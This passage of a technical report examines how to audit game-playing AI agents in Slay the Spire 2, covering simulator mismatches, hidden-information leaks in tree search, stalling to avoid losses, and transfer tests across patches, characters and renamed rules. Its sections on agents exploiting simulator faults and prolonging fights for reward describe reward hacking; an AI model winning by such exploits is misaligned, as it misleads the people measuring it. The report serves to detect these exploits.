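The alternative is to rewrite the rules in a faster program. Chen and colleagues built one for combat that ran 30 to 50 times faster than the game's own code. In tests with random decks, it matched the game on 98 to 99% of combat steps. But on third-act boss positions from real runs, it diverged from the game almost from the first step, and they withdrew it.

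A simulator that matches the game on 99% of steps can still get many fights wrong. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, the simulator would get every step right in only about 60% of 50-step fights. Mismatches aren't independent, though, because they tend to come from particular cards and relics. Random decks may contain few of the combinations that a strong agent builds by the third act, so the simulator can have a high average match on random decks and still be wrong in the fights that decide most runs.

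Chen and colleagues used a stricter method, the lock-step test, on sts2-sim, a different rewrite of the rules. The test starts the game and the simulator from the same seed. At each decision, AlphaDefect's Silent network chooses an action from what the game shows, and both programs carry it out. The test then compares everything the agent would see and every legal action in the two programs, and stops the run at the first difference.

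At first, 647 of 1,000 runs matched all the way through. The mismatches had eleven causes, such as the order in which one card's effects resolve and the counters on a few relics. After the developers fixed these and added two decisions that the simulator used to skip, 999 runs matched.

Chen and colleagues then trained a new Silent network entirely in the simulator. It won 71.6% of 1,000 runs there but 69.3% on the same seeds in the real game. It won 44 seeds only in the simulator and 21 only in the game, a split that would be unlikely if the engine made no difference (p = 0.006). The network may have learned to use small differences that remained in the training version, but they didn't investigate the cause. Their lock-step test also covers only the actions of one network, so cards that network seldom takes get little checking. Such a test is most useful when the agent under suspicion chooses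 the actions.

### Playing the released game

A more direct check is to run the agent in the commercial game. Chen and colleagues did this with a mod, an add-on that passes the game's state to their networks and carries out the networks' choices. On a public livestream, the networks won 645 of 866 runs at A10, and their win rates in the headless engine would give 642.5 wins. The difference is 0.3 percentage points (interval −2.7 to +3.3), so faults in the headless engine are unlikely to have added more than about three points to the combined win rate.

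The total leaves out 28 Regent runs in which a packaging fault had wiped part of the network's input. The network won only 11 of them. Adding them back would give 656 wins against about 664 expected, still well within chance. The total includes runs that Chen and colleagues resumed after a crash, and the networks won 28 of 31 of those. The figure is probably high because longer runs have more time to crash and are also more likely to end in a win. Without the resumed runs, the overall win rate is still about 74%.

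The livestream can't reveal every kind of exploit. If the network's input contained hidden information in both places, or if the released game had a fault that helped the agent, both win rates would rise and still match.

The only available comparison for *Balatro* shows a gap between simulated and real win rates. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (P, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a community project whose agent, on the lowest difficulty, won about 30% of runs in a simulator and 25% in the real game. The simulator covered only part of the game, so the agent may have lost some real runs because of content the simulator lacked. The gap could also be due to chance. If the 25% came from 100 real runs, for example, its 95% Wilson interval would be 17.5% to 34.3%, which includes 30%.

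An agent trained in a simulator still needs to be tested, even if the simulator matches the game. P and colleagues wrote their own simulator and automated a step-by-step comparison of its state with the live game's. But they never tested their agent in the live game or on seeds held out from training, so they accept that it may have overfitted to the simulator's random numbers.

### Details of the interface

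The software between the agent and the game can also change results. Chen and Xie's host collects gold rewards automatically and plays one minigame by a fixed rule. Every agent they compare gets the same help, so the comparisons remain fair, but the host makes a small share of the decisions in a run.

Other interface details reduced the number of wins. AlphaSpire, another agent for the sequel, has a network that can handle only a limited number of actions. When the game offered more, the network treated all of them as equally good. This happened 227 times across 61 of the Ironclad games that Chen and Xie ran, and 4 of AlphaSpire's 14 wins came in such games. A smaller problem for language models was that the text interface sometimes printed a file name in place of an energy icon in a card's description.

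### Seeing what the player can't see

In the original *Slay the Spire*, a player who quits mid-fight and then continues restarts that fight with the same random outcomes. The player now knows which cards will come up in the first few turns and can plan around them. Players call this "save and load".

Chen and colleagues explain that AI researchers also use the term "save and load" for something more powerful, which is giving an agent access to the seed. Such an agent can run a copy of the game forward and see exactly what each choice will lead to. This agent's win rate isn't comparable with that of an agent that sees only the screen. A language model that controls the real game with a mouse and keyboard could use ordinary save and load, unless the testers block it or check the logs for it.

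Search can accidentally reveal future outcomes to an agent if it doesn't reset every relevant random-number generator. AlphaDefect's tree search had such a leak until 17 November 2026. The game uses several generators, and the search didn't reset the ones that decide rewards after a fight. A simulation that reached the end of a fight therefore showed the actual gold, potions and elite relics the player would get. After fixing this, Chen and colleagues repeated the Fool's test on the same 3,000 seeds, and the win rate fell from 68.4% to 68.0%. The interval for the change runs from −1.7 to +0.9 percentage points, so the leak can't have added much to the win rate. It didn't affect the greedy win rates.

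Some generators still aren't reset. Chen and colleagues traced the ones in the headless engine and concluded that none affects a fight once it has begun. They expect the remaining leaks to be small but haven't measured them directly. They did test a version of the search that saw the true future. On 618 third-act positions, its win rate was 2.8 points higher than the normal version's, with an interval from 0 to 5.5. That figure applies only to this search, and a program that made better use of the same knowledge could gain much more.

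The agent's ordinary input can also contain a leak. Chen and Xie's network receives the internal identifier of each enemy's next move as well as the visible intent. If two moves look the same on screen but lead to different behaviour later, the identifier could help the network tell them apart. Spire Mentor's search didn't receive the identifier when Chen and Xie compared the two agents. Training and testing a network without the identifier would measure any advantage, but Chen and Xie report no such result. AlphaDefect's network receives the visible intent, plus probabilities for later moves based on each enemy's known patterns. It also receives damage figures calculated by the engine, but these aren't a leak because a player could work them out from the screen.

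AlphaDefect uses hidden information during training. The part of the network that estimates how well a run is going receives the real draw order and upcoming encounters, while the part that chooses actions does not. This is a standard technique, but an auditor should check the code to confirm that the two parts receive different inputs.

The released game has also had a leak. GosuGamers reported that Mega Crit admitted information from one part of a run could sometimes narrow down outcomes elsewhere because of how the game generated random numbers. PC Gamer's *Slay the Spire 2 patch fixes RNG bug* credits a player with proving that the fault existed. Some patterns were strong. In *Three probabilistic facts about Slay the Spire 2's game mechanics (beta v0.107.0)*, a player called rdmuser calculated that one option at the start of a run, which comes with a random curse, would give the same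 curse about 54% of the time in one version of the first act.

A network could learn a pattern like this from play, without access to the seed or any hidden information. The resulting wins would still be exploits, since they would depend on a fault that the developer has repaired. Comparing the headless engine with the released game wouldn't expose them, because the game's own code contains the fault. Testers would have to run the agent on a version with corrected random numbers.

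### Fights that never end

An agent can also avoid losing by never finishing a run. If testers leave unfinished runs out of the count, stalling raises the win rate. In training, stalling can also earn the agent more reward. For instance, AlphaDefect's reward in practice fights includes the change in HP, so an agent whose deck can heal might gain by prolonging a fight it is almost certain to win.

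Chen and colleagues found a similar unintended incentive. The network's estimates of future reward were too low on the screens just after a fight, which made ending the fight look worse than continuing it. They changed the training algorithm to take its estimate later, at the next map decision.

Both teams use rules to stop endless play. During training, Chen and Xie end a run as a loss after 30 identical actions outside combat, 150 turns in one fight, or 300 actions in one turn. The last limit would also make the infinite combination described earlier count as a loss, because killing the boss with it takes 100 rounds of four cards, or 400 actions. A network trained under this rule would learn to avoid a legal way of winning.

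AlphaDefect's tests on v0.113.1 use rules based on progress instead. The engine ends the player's turn when the same position occurs a fourth time in a row with almost no change in the enemies' HP and block. It counts a fight as lost after 20 consecutive turns in which no enemy dies and the enemies' total HP reaches no new low. These rules allow an infinite combination that keeps doing damage to continue. Chen and colleagues didn't use them in their main tests on v0.111.0, but applying them to the Silent's 1,000 seeds changed only one result, so stalling played almost no part in the Silent's win rate.

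### How to audit the wins

Suppose someone trains an agent in METR's copy of *Slay the Spire*, where a fault lets the player remove two cards in one shop visit, and reports that the agent wins half its runs. An auditor who doesn't know about the fault could find it as follows.

An auditor should replay the logs, which requires the exact game version, the seed and every action, and first confirm that each replay ends with the logged result. Chen and Xie did this for all 23 finished games that language models played through their text interface. They couldn't do it for eight games that GPT-6 Astra played from screenshots and lost, because they had recorded neither the seeds nor the images, and they left those games out of their statistics. Early-access versions of the game may disappear, so Chen and colleagues publish a digital fingerprint of the code they used.

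The auditor sorts the wins by measures such as number of decisions, damage taken, deck size, gold spent and cards played per turn, then watches those at the extremes. In this example, unusually small decks would suggest a problem with the shop. Watching a random sample also helps. If one win in twenty relies on an exploit, a sample of 60 will include at least one such win about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The person watching must know the game well enough to recognise an exploit.

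An auditor can test a suspicious move by trying it in the released game. In this case, the released game's shop doesn't let the player remove a second card, so the simulator is at fault. If the game had allowed it, the auditor would need to check the card text and patch notes to see whether the move was legal or a bug in the game itself.

To measure how much a fault contributes to the win rate, the auditor can repair it and rerun the same network on the same seeds. If the repair changes later random draws, sharing seeds helps less and the auditor will need more runs. If the win rate drops from 50% to 35%, the fault added 15 percentage points for the network as currently trained. Part of the drop may come from habits that no longer suit the game, such as saving gold for a second removal, so the developers should also train the network further in the repaired simulator. If its win rate then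 recovers to 45%, the network can get 10 of those 15 points without the fault.

Training in the repaired simulator can lead the agent to a different exploit that was less rewarding before the repair, so the auditor has to inspect the retrained agent's wins as well.

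## Testing on new characters, difficulty levels and game versions

An agent can pass every check described so far while encountering almost nothing new. AlphaDefect's Defect network trained on 6.7 billion decisions, and a Defect run takes about 800 decisions, so its training was equivalent to about eight million runs. A new seed changes the map and the order of cards, but it rarely includes a card, relic or enemy that the network hasn't already handled thousands of times.

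Benchmark designers often rely on new random seeds to rule out memorisation. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) introduced *BALROG*, a set of six games for testing language models. They argue that simple memorisation is of little use because the games generate their levels randomly, so a model is unlikely to see the same one twice. This prevents an agent from relying on a memorised list of moves, but it could still rely on a practised response to every familiar card.

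Testing on new seeds can also fail to show how little of the game an agent uses. Chen and colleagues noticed that their Silent network narrowed its strategy during training and now rarely builds a deck around Shivs. It almost never takes Knife Trap, a Shiv card that human players take 38% of the time. They also trained a second Silent network, which began by practising from positions in human runs and uses both Shivs and poison. It wins 72.7% of runs and the first network wins 71.3%, so the two look equally good on new seeds. But if a patch ruined the poison cards, only the second network would have much practice with an alternative.

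### How far a variant is from training

To find out whether an agent's knowledge carries over, testers need a held-out variant, meaning a version of the game that the agent never met in training. These are the main kinds, starting with the one closest to the training game:

- A balance patch changes the numbers on some cards and enemies, and may add or remove a few.
- Another Ascension level keeps the cards and changes the handicaps.
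- A new mode adds handicaps that no Ascension level has.
- Another character brings a new starting deck, card pool and mechanics, but climbs the same kind of map.
- Another game may share only general ideas, such as spending limited energy well.

The order is rough because patches vary so much. Version 0.107.1 changed 38 cards and 10 relics and replaced the boss Doormaker with a new one, Aeonglass, according to Untapped.gg, a site that publishes the game's patch notes. A patch can also affect one character far more than the rest. Untapped.gg reports that version 0.110.0 greatly reworked the Silent's poison cards, and PCGamesN's *New Slay the Spire 2 patch notes* describes an earlier patch that gave the Ironclad a new healing card. The difficulty level A10 may also be harder in one version than in another, because the game's first major update made big changes to progression and the economy,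 as GosuGamers reported.

New cards are a weaker test than new enemies. An agent can keep its win rate by turning down every card it doesn't recognise, but it has to fight a new boss at the end of an act.

### Separating a harder game from failed transfer

Suppose an agent wins 70% of runs in the familiar game and 30% in a variant. Its knowledge may have failed to carry over, or the variant may be harder for everyone. To separate these explanations, testers need a control, and the most useful one is a comparable agent that trained on the variant. The fall in the win rate then splits into two parts:

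p_old − p_new = (p_old − p_trained) + (p_trained − p_new)

Here p_old is the agent's win rate in the familiar game, p_new is its win rate in the variant, and p_trained is the control's win rate in the variant. The difference p_old − p_trained estimates how much harder the variant is, and p_trained − p_new estimates how much lower the agent's win rate is because it never trained on the variant.

Dread mode shows why a control trained on the new difficulty matters. The mode was added in v0.113.0 and puts further handicaps on top of A10. Chen and colleagues took a Defect network from the standard game and trained it further in Dread mode. They did this twice, and the better of the two networks won 16.8% of 1,000 runs. On the same version without Dread mode, their standard Defect network wins about 76%. They don't report how that network does in Dread mode without the extra training, but suppose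 it won 10%. Of the 66-point drop, about 59 points would come from the harder game and only about 7 from the lack of training, so most of the drop wouldn't be evidence that the network lacked understanding.

The 16.8% control is probably slightly inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the better network on the same seeds they used to report its win rate. The larger problem is that the control network may be weak. At A10, Chen and Xie's networks win 8% of runs, while AlphaDefect's win more than 60% on later versions of the game. With only Chen and Xie's result, A10 would look nearly unwinnable for a network that plays without search. A better training method might similarly raise the win rate in Dread mode, so the 59 points measure difficulty only for agents of roughly this strength.

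Testers can also use a solver or skilled human players as the control. A solver can show that a particular fight was winnable, but if it is given the coming draws, it sets a standard that no player without that information could meet. Solvers for single fights also don't build decks. Humans play the whole run, and they learn a new rule by reading it. But the people who upload runs differ between versions. Chen and colleagues give human win rates on both v0.111.0 and v0.113.1 for only one character, the Necrobinder. Players won 16.4% of 19,028 runs on the older version and 11.5% of 707 on the newer one. The newer version may be harder for the Necrobinder, or the first people to upload runs may have been weaker players or still getting used to the changes.

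The table compares the available results, all from Chen and colleagues and all for greedy play. Dashes mark figures that they don't report.

| Variant | Network | Familiar game | Variant, untrained | Variant, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.113.1 | Defect | 77.2% | 75.9% | – |
| v0.113.1 | Silent | 71.3% | 71.1% | 79.7%, 81.6% (Huang's two networks) |
| Dread mode | Defect | 75.9% | – | 16.8% |
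| Necrobinder | Fool | 62.2% | 0% | 63.1% |

### A later version of the game

The Defect network had not trained on v0.113.0 or v0.113.1, and Chen and colleagues had to extend its input before it could play the newer version. They expanded its vocabulary of identifiers from 2,290 to 2,557, but the embeddings for the new items were untrained. They also widened the content table, which holds a row of attributes for each item, from 1,072 columns to 1,195.

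The network therefore receives a new card as a row of mostly familiar attributes and has learned nothing about that card in particular. If an existing card's numbers change, its embedding still reflects the old version, while the table and the engine's damage figures reflect the new one.

The Defect network won 76.7% of its runs on the old version and 76.9% on the new one, but the two tests used different seeds. Chen and colleagues also ran it on the same 1,000 seeds under both versions, and its win rate fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. Because the same seed can lead to a different run after a patch, these results are best treated as separate samples, which gives an interval for the change of −6.7 to +0.7 points. Combining both tests gives win rates of 77.2% on the old version (2,500 runs) and 75.9% on the new one (2,000 runs). The interval for that change is −3.8 to +1.2 points, so if the patch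 lowered the network's win rate, it didn't lower it by much.

The Silent network did equally well. It won 71.1% of 3,000 runs on v0.113.1, after the same extension of its input.

These results are good evidence that the networks don't depend on the exact build they trained on. How much more they show depends on what the patch changed for each character. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the 267 additional identifiers can appear in a Defect run. Version 0.113.0 added the Fool, who has his own card pool, so many of them probably belong to cards that a Defect player rarely or never sees. If the patch barely changed the Defect's cards and enemies, the 75.9% result is close to another test on new seeds.

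An assessor could use the patch notes and run logs to check how much new or changed content the agent faced. The notes list the changes that apply to the character, and the logs show how often each changed card, relic or enemy appeared and whether the agent took any of the new cards. If new or changed content appeared in only one run in twenty, the win rate would fall by at most five percentage points even if the agent lost every such run because it couldn't handle that content.

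There is also no proper control for either character. Haobo Huang's two Silent networks trained on v0.113.1, and their win rates on that version are about nine and ten percentage points higher than that of AlphaDefect's Silent network. That gap doesn't measure failed transfer, because Huang's smaller network also trained on eleven times as many decisions as AlphaDefect's, and the larger one started by imitating the smaller one. Measuring what AlphaDefect's Silent network lost by not training on v0.113.1 would require repeating AlphaDefect's own training on that version.

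Chen and Xie's Silent network would allow a harder test than AlphaDefect's, because it trained on v0.107.1, before v0.110.0 reworked the poison cards. AlphaDefect's Silent network trained on v0.111.0, so it never had to adjust to that change. Chen and Xie's network wins 67.6% of runs at A0 but only 2.4% at A10, which is too low to detect a fall. Testing it at A0 on v0.111.0, alongside a similar network trained on that version, would show how well it handles a change to one of the character's main mechanics.

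Chen and colleagues believe that a network can cope with new cards because of the content table, but they haven't compared their network with one that lacks the table. If they are right, some of the credit for the transfer belongs to the people who chose which attributes to list. The developers described the new cards in terms the network already used. A patch that introduced a mechanic with no column in the old table would be a much harder test.

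### Other Ascension levels

Chen and Xie's five networks win an average of 80.2% of runs at difficulty level A0, 71.5% at A4, 51.8% at A8, 22.8% at A9 and 8.1% at A10. These win rates don't measure transfer to new difficulty levels, because none of the levels was held out of training. The networks trained on progressively harder levels, and four of the five released networks finished with a period at A10 only.

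Much of the drop from A9 to A10 comes from A10's second final boss. Chen and Xie replayed an earlier version of the Ironclad network on 400 seeds at A10. It reached the first boss in 63% of runs, beat it in 64% of those, and beat the second in 32% of the runs where it had beaten the first. It therefore beat the first boss in about 40% of all runs, close to the released Ironclad network's 39.3% win rate at A9, which has only one final boss. The network seems to play about equally well up to that point at both levels, and then usually loses the second fight at A10.

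To test transfer properly, developers would leave a difficulty level out of training. They could train one agent up to A8 and another up to A9, then compare the two at A9.

Chen and Xie do have evidence on whether training at hard levels helps at easier ones. They trained three of their networks for about 200 million more decisions, all at A10. The Defect network's win rate rose from 3.0% to 7.8% at A10. It also rose at levels the network was no longer practising, from 15.8% to 24.4% at A9, from 45.9% to 55.1% at A8 and from 69.9% to 76.8% at A4. At A0 it stayed about the same. So most of what the network learned at the hardest level was also useful at other levels.

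The extra training may have made the Necrobinder network worse at A0, where it won 372 of 512 runs before the training and 345 after it (72.7% versus 67.4%, p = 0.044). Correcting for the three characters Chen and Xie checked at A0 raises the p-value to about 0.13, so the loss could be chance. The released Ironclad network had a similar small loss at A0 after its own extra training, from 479 wins to 460. If these losses are real, the extra training gave the networks habits that suit A10 but don't help at A0. Chen and Xie found that changing only the difficulty number in a network's input rarely changed its choices, whereas a player who understood the handicaps would adjust to each level.

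### Another character

Chen and colleagues had the Fool's network play as the Necrobinder without any further training. It won none of 192 runs, which puts its true win rate below 2% with 95% confidence. It reached floor 17 on average, about as far as it had got with its own character after 120 of roughly 24,000 training updates.

A good control for this result is a network trained on the Necrobinder with much the same method, which wins 63.1% of runs, slightly more than the Fool's network wins with the Fool. Nearly all of the fall in win rate is therefore due to failed transfer, not to the Necrobinder being harder to win with.

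It is less clear what failed. The network had little or no chance to learn embeddings for the Necrobinder's cards while it trained on the Fool. The engine also reports some character-specific quantities, such as upcoming poison damage for the Silent, in input columns that stay empty for other characters. A network trained only on the Fool would not have learned what the Necrobinder's columns mean. A person in the same position would have to play unfamiliar cards without their text, using only a list of attributes and some unlabelled numbers.

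The Regent network still won 11 of 28 livestreamed runs when a packaging fault had set its card and relic embeddings to zero. The comparison with the Fool's network is loose, because the rest of the Regent network had trained on the Regent and zeros may do less harm than arbitrary untrained values. Still, it suggests that the Fool's network also lacked general knowledge of how to play the Necrobinder, such as which kinds of deck work.

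The 0% win rate therefore rules out the strong claim that the network learned principles of the game it can apply to any character straight away. The network may still have learned something reusable. Developers could test that with a warm start, by training the Fool's network on the Necrobinder and comparing its progress with that of a network starting from random weights. If the warm-started network reached a 50% win rate after half as many decisions as the other, much of its knowledge must have carried over. Chen and colleagues haven't tried this, as they trained the Necrobinder's network from scratch.

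Training one network on several characters might also help, since it would have to learn what they have in common. Chen and Xie first trained a single network on all five characters, then split it into specialists. They don't report how the shared network did with a character it had never played.

### Language models and a newly released game

A language model doesn't need a trained embedding for each card, because it can read the card's text. That makes a new character or even a new game a fairer test for language models than for AlphaDefect's networks, but it's hard to know what is new to a language model.

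*Slay the Spire 2* was unusually well suited to such tests when it went on sale on 5 March 2026 (Bhatnagar, *New Slay the Spire 2 Update Patch Notes Revealed*), because guides to the finished game could hardly have reached any model's training data. Three of its five characters came from the original game, while the Regent and the Necrobinder were new, so testers could compare familiar and unfamiliar material within one game.

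In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026), a player describes trying this in the month the game was released. The player wrote a mod that gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later Claude Opus 4.6, the full visible game state as text. The models could also keep notes within and between runs.

The two models played four runs as the Necrobinder and never beat the first boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion, Osty, who takes the damage that gets past the player's block. When a hit exceeds Osty's remaining HP, Osty dies and the player takes the rest. One starting card deals extra damage equal to Osty's HP, so cards that strengthen Osty improve both defence and attack. The game state included a plain-English explanation of how Osty worked on every turn, yet neither model built its play around him.

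Opus then played the Ironclad, a returning character, and got through the first act and deep into the second. It lost to a boss introduced in the sequel. This boss starts a timer at 4 and adds cards to the player's deck that delay the countdown. The on-screen description suggests that something will happen at zero but doesn't specify what. Opus left the cards unplayed to see what would happen, and the boss killed it.

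The Osty failure is more informative than the death to the boss, because the model had been told how Osty worked but had to guess what the timer did. Still, this is one player's reading of a handful of runs, and the weaker model played some of the Necrobinder ones. The Necrobinder is probably also harder to win with. On a later version at A0, Chen and Xie's trained networks win 72.7% of runs with the Necrobinder and 89.8% with the Ironclad. The comparison is rough, but the gap seems too small for difficulty alone to explain four losses before the second act.

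Knowledge of the original game seems to have helped Opus with the Ironclad. That knowledge is probably detailed, because Opus 4.6 also wrote a mostly playable copy of the original for METR, which would be hard without knowing the cards well, whether from memory or by looking them up. But knowledge of the original can also mislead a model. Both models kept refusing new cards to keep their decks small. This is common advice for later in a run, but following it in the first act, when the starting cards are weak, tends to lose the game.

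A model that knows the right advice may not follow it. Paglieri and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often died from eating rotten food in the roguelike *NetHack*, although it correctly called rotten food dangerous when they asked. A model that fails in a familiar game may therefore be unable to use what it knows, so testers can't attribute every failure in a new game to novelty.

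A test on an obscure game avoids most of the carry-over. Epoch AI chose the board game *Earthborne Rangers* partly because models were unlikely to know it from training, so the test can show whether a model learns the game over repeated playthroughs. In Epoch AI's early experiments, scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play and well below those of an expert human. Epoch AI has seen frontier models do better since the release of GPT-6 Astra, scoring above the median human on average and occasionally matching top players. Some of that rise may come from one overpowered card that Epoch AI later banned. Even so, the early results no longer describe the best models, and the March runs of *Slay the Spire 2* may also be out of date.

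### How guides wear away the novelty

A new game is unfamiliar to models for only a short time, because players publish guides and wikis within weeks and later models train on them. This is a form of contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. Here the leaked material is mostly advice, such as which cards work together and how to beat each boss. A model trained on this advice may play the Necrobinder well without having worked out how Osty works from the card text.

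By autumn 2026, the possibility that models had seen guides in training made results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, playing without a wiki through Chen and Xie's text interface, lost all 11 of its games at A10, the highest difficulty, but reached the final bosses in five. It got to floor 34.5 on average, slightly further than their trained networks on the same seeds and far better than the four runs that ended in the first act. Astra may be better at working out rules from text, or it may have seen months of guides in training. Win rates and floors reached don't distinguish between these explanations.

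A wiki available during play has the same effect without any training. The models in Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark had one, and at the highest difficulties they won more often in the sequel (up to 35%) than in the original (up to 20%). The original also required an extra boss, and the wiki made the sequel more familiar, so the lower win rate in the older game doesn't show that familiarity is unimportant. Looking up a card and using the information well is a useful skill, but it isn't evidence that a model could have worked out the mechanic by itself.

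Patches during early access keep adding content, so testers can use material that is newer than the guides a model has read. The Fool arrived in November 2026, so a model whose training ended before then can't have read about him. A tester could have one model play both the Fool and the Ironclad on the same version, with no wiki or web access. The two characters seem about equally hard, since Chen and colleagues' networks win 62.2% of runs with the Fool and 67.9% with the Ironclad, while human players win 13.4% and 10.9%. If the language model did much worse with the Fool, unfamiliarity would be the likely reason. Detecting a gap as large as 60% versus 30% would take about 42 runs with each character, at a difficulty low enough for the model to win a fair share of them.

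Before the runs, the tester can also ask the model what some of the new cards do without showing their text. A model that answers correctly has seen those cards before. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that the material is new to the model, since it may have learned general advice about a character without being able to say what any one card does.

After a patch, a model may still rely on outdated guides. A model trained on guides from spring 2026 may have learned how to beat Doormaker, a boss that no longer appears in v0.107.1, and may remember old numbers for the 38 cards that the same patch changed. If it plays a changed card by the old number even though the new one is on screen, its win rate depends more on the guides than on reading the rules.

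## Changing rules and card names on purpose

Testers who control the game engine can change a single rule, or only the names on the cards, without waiting for a patch. They can keep everything else the same and work out in advance how a player who follows the rules should respond.

Researchers tested language models this way well before the current agents existed. *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (MIT News) describes tests in which models did well on familiar versions of a task but struggled with altered ones. Games suit such tests because a program can check which moves are legal and often which move is best.

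### Names by rules

The examples here use Bash, an attack card from the Ironclad's starting deck that makes an enemy Vulnerable. Attacks normally deal 50% more damage to a Vulnerable enemy. Testers can change the names, the rules, both or neither:

| | Rules kept | Rules changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Names kept** | The ordinary game | Bash applies Vulnerable, which now doubles damage |
| **Names changed** | "Quell" applies "Frayed", which adds 50% | "Quell" applies "Frayed", which doubles damage |

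An agent that chooses its moves based on the rules should ignore the card names. It should play differently under the doubling rule, but only in positions where doubling changes the best move.

If a language model plays well in the ordinary game but much worse once the cards have new names, it was probably relying on advice it learned under the old names. But invented words may also be harder to keep track of, so testers should try several sets of names.

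The most useful comparison is between the two versions with the doubling rule. If the model handles Frayed correctly but keeps treating Vulnerable as a 50% bonus, it can reason with the new rule, but the familiar word is interfering. If it fails under both names, testers can ask it how much damage an attack would now do. A wrong answer suggests that it hasn't taken in the rule, and a right one suggests that it can't use the rule to plan.

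For a trained network such as AlphaDefect's, which never sees the printed names, changing them is useless as a test.

A rule change raises a different problem, because the network's input may not show it. Even if developers add Vulnerable's damage bonus to the input, that number was the same in every training position, so the network could not have learned what another value would mean. A fair test therefore requires retraining the network, for example with bonuses of 25%, 50% and 75%, before testing it at 100%. Good play at 100% would be evidence that the network had learned how the bonus works.

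*MetaOthello* (2026) applies both kinds of change to networks that learn a board game from sequences of moves. One version keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles which symbol stands for which square. Two others change the rules. In one, a move flips only the outermost two of the pieces it traps, and in the other, it removes the trapped pieces from the board. Because the networks train on these versions, the experiment can show what they learn about each one, but not how they would handle a rule they hadn't seen before.

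### One position under two rules

The player has 11 HP and 3 energy and holds Bash, three Strikes and one Defend. Bash costs 2 energy, deals 8 damage and applies Vulnerable. A Strike costs 1 energy and deals 6 damage, and Defend costs 1 and gives 5 block. *MiniStS* (Bateni and Whitehead, 2024) gives the same damage values for the original game. The enemy has 20 HP and will attack for 15.

| Play | Damage if Vulnerable adds 50% | Damage if Vulnerable doubles | Outcome |
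|---|---|---|---|
| Three Strikes | 18 | 18 | The player dies |
| Bash, then Strike | 8 + 9 = 17 | 8 + 12 = 20 | The player dies under the old rule and wins under the new one |
| Strike, then Bash | 14 | 14 | The player dies |
| Bash and Defend | 8 | 8 | The player survives with 1 HP |
| Two Strikes and Defend | 12 | 12 | The player survives with 1 HP |

Under the normal rule, no attack kills the enemy, so the player must use Defend. Under the doubling rule, Bash followed by Strike wins at once.

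A preview of each card's current damage doesn't reveal this. At the start of the turn, it shows 8 for Bash and 6 for a Strike under both rules, because the enemy isn't Vulnerable yet. The total is 14, short of 20. Strike's preview rises to 12 only after the player uses Bash. To see the win beforehand, an agent has to know how much Bash will increase Strike's damage, or find out by simulating the turn.

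An agent could win from this position without planning, which weakens it as a test. Bash followed by Defend is a good play under the old rule, so the agent might open with Bash out of habit. It would then see that Strike deals 12 damage and the enemy has 12 HP, and play Strike to win.

Testers can fix this by giving the player 6 HP and replacing one Strike with a second Defend. Under the old rule, the player now needs both Defends to survive, which leaves too little energy for Bash, so opening with Bash loses. Under the new rule, opening with Bash is the only way to win this turn. A network that receives only the position and the damage previews gets the same input in both games, so in greedy play it will make the same first move in both. Testers therefore know without running an experiment that this move can't be best in both games.

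Researchers can learn more from this position by varying the enemy's HP. With this hand, Bash and Strike kill an enemy with up to 17 HP under the old rule and up to 20 under the new one. An agent that follows the rules should therefore switch from attacking to defending at 18 HP in the ordinary game and at 21 HP in the altered one. An agent that just becomes more aggressive when it reads the word "doubles" would still attack at 21 HP and die.

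### When only the names change

The largest renaming test covers 35 games, including chess, checkers and Pac-Man. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of each game in a formal logic language. In the renaming test, the models had to work out the game's state after five given moves. This measures whether a model can apply the rules, and doesn't involve choosing good moves.

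Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, got the state exactly right in 73.4% of tests with the original names. That rate fell to 64.3% when random strings replaced the names, 58.3% with generic labels such as "term1", and 52.3% with unrelated everyday words. GPT-OSS 120B dropped from 38.9% to between 1.4% and 8.3%. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with partial credit for nearly correct answers, which hardly changed, but GPT-OSS 120B lost most of its exactly correct answers.

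Everyday words probably hurt performance most because they already have meanings. Renaming Bash as "Chair" would therefore test resistance to distraction as well as reliance on memory, so made-up words are a better choice. Names also mattered more over longer sequences. With generic labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's disadvantage grew from 8.9 percentage points after one move to 18.1 after ten. In *Slay the Spire*, a harness that shows the full state at every decision should limit this growth.

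Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised a game more thoroughly and scored individual moves. In one version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the winner is the first to hold three that add up to 15. The numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is tic-tac-toe without the board. A harder version adds 5 to every number and makes the target 30.

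Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted how often each model chose one of the best moves, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They used smaller models because the strongest ones made almost no mistakes at tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Best moves, ordinary tic-tac-toe | Best moves, numbers adding up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
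| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Two models got worse and three did slightly better, so most of them don't seem to depend on the familiar board. But a model that recognises the disguised game could still be playing from memory. Tic-tac-toe was named in 92% of the summaries of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's reasoning for the plain numbers version and in 26% for the harder one. The model still played almost perfectly in the harder version, which suggests that it was working out the moves, though it may have recognised the game more often than it mentioned.

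A language model could easily recognise "Quell" as Bash, since it is still a two-energy attack that deals 8 damage and adds a 50% bonus. Testers should ask the model afterwards whether it recognised the card. They should also allow it enough output, because Rada and Lisý's models wrote more per move as the disguises got harder. A strict length limit could make a model look dependent on names when its reasoning had only been cut short.

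### When the rules change

Świechowski and colleagues came across altered rules by accident in a trading game called *farmers*. The game's formal description omitted two rules that common sense would supply. Without them, a player who acquires one type of goods loses any other type they hold. Two Gemini models predicted moves as if the missing rules were there. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. So the model could detect the unusual rules but didn't follow them while working through the game.

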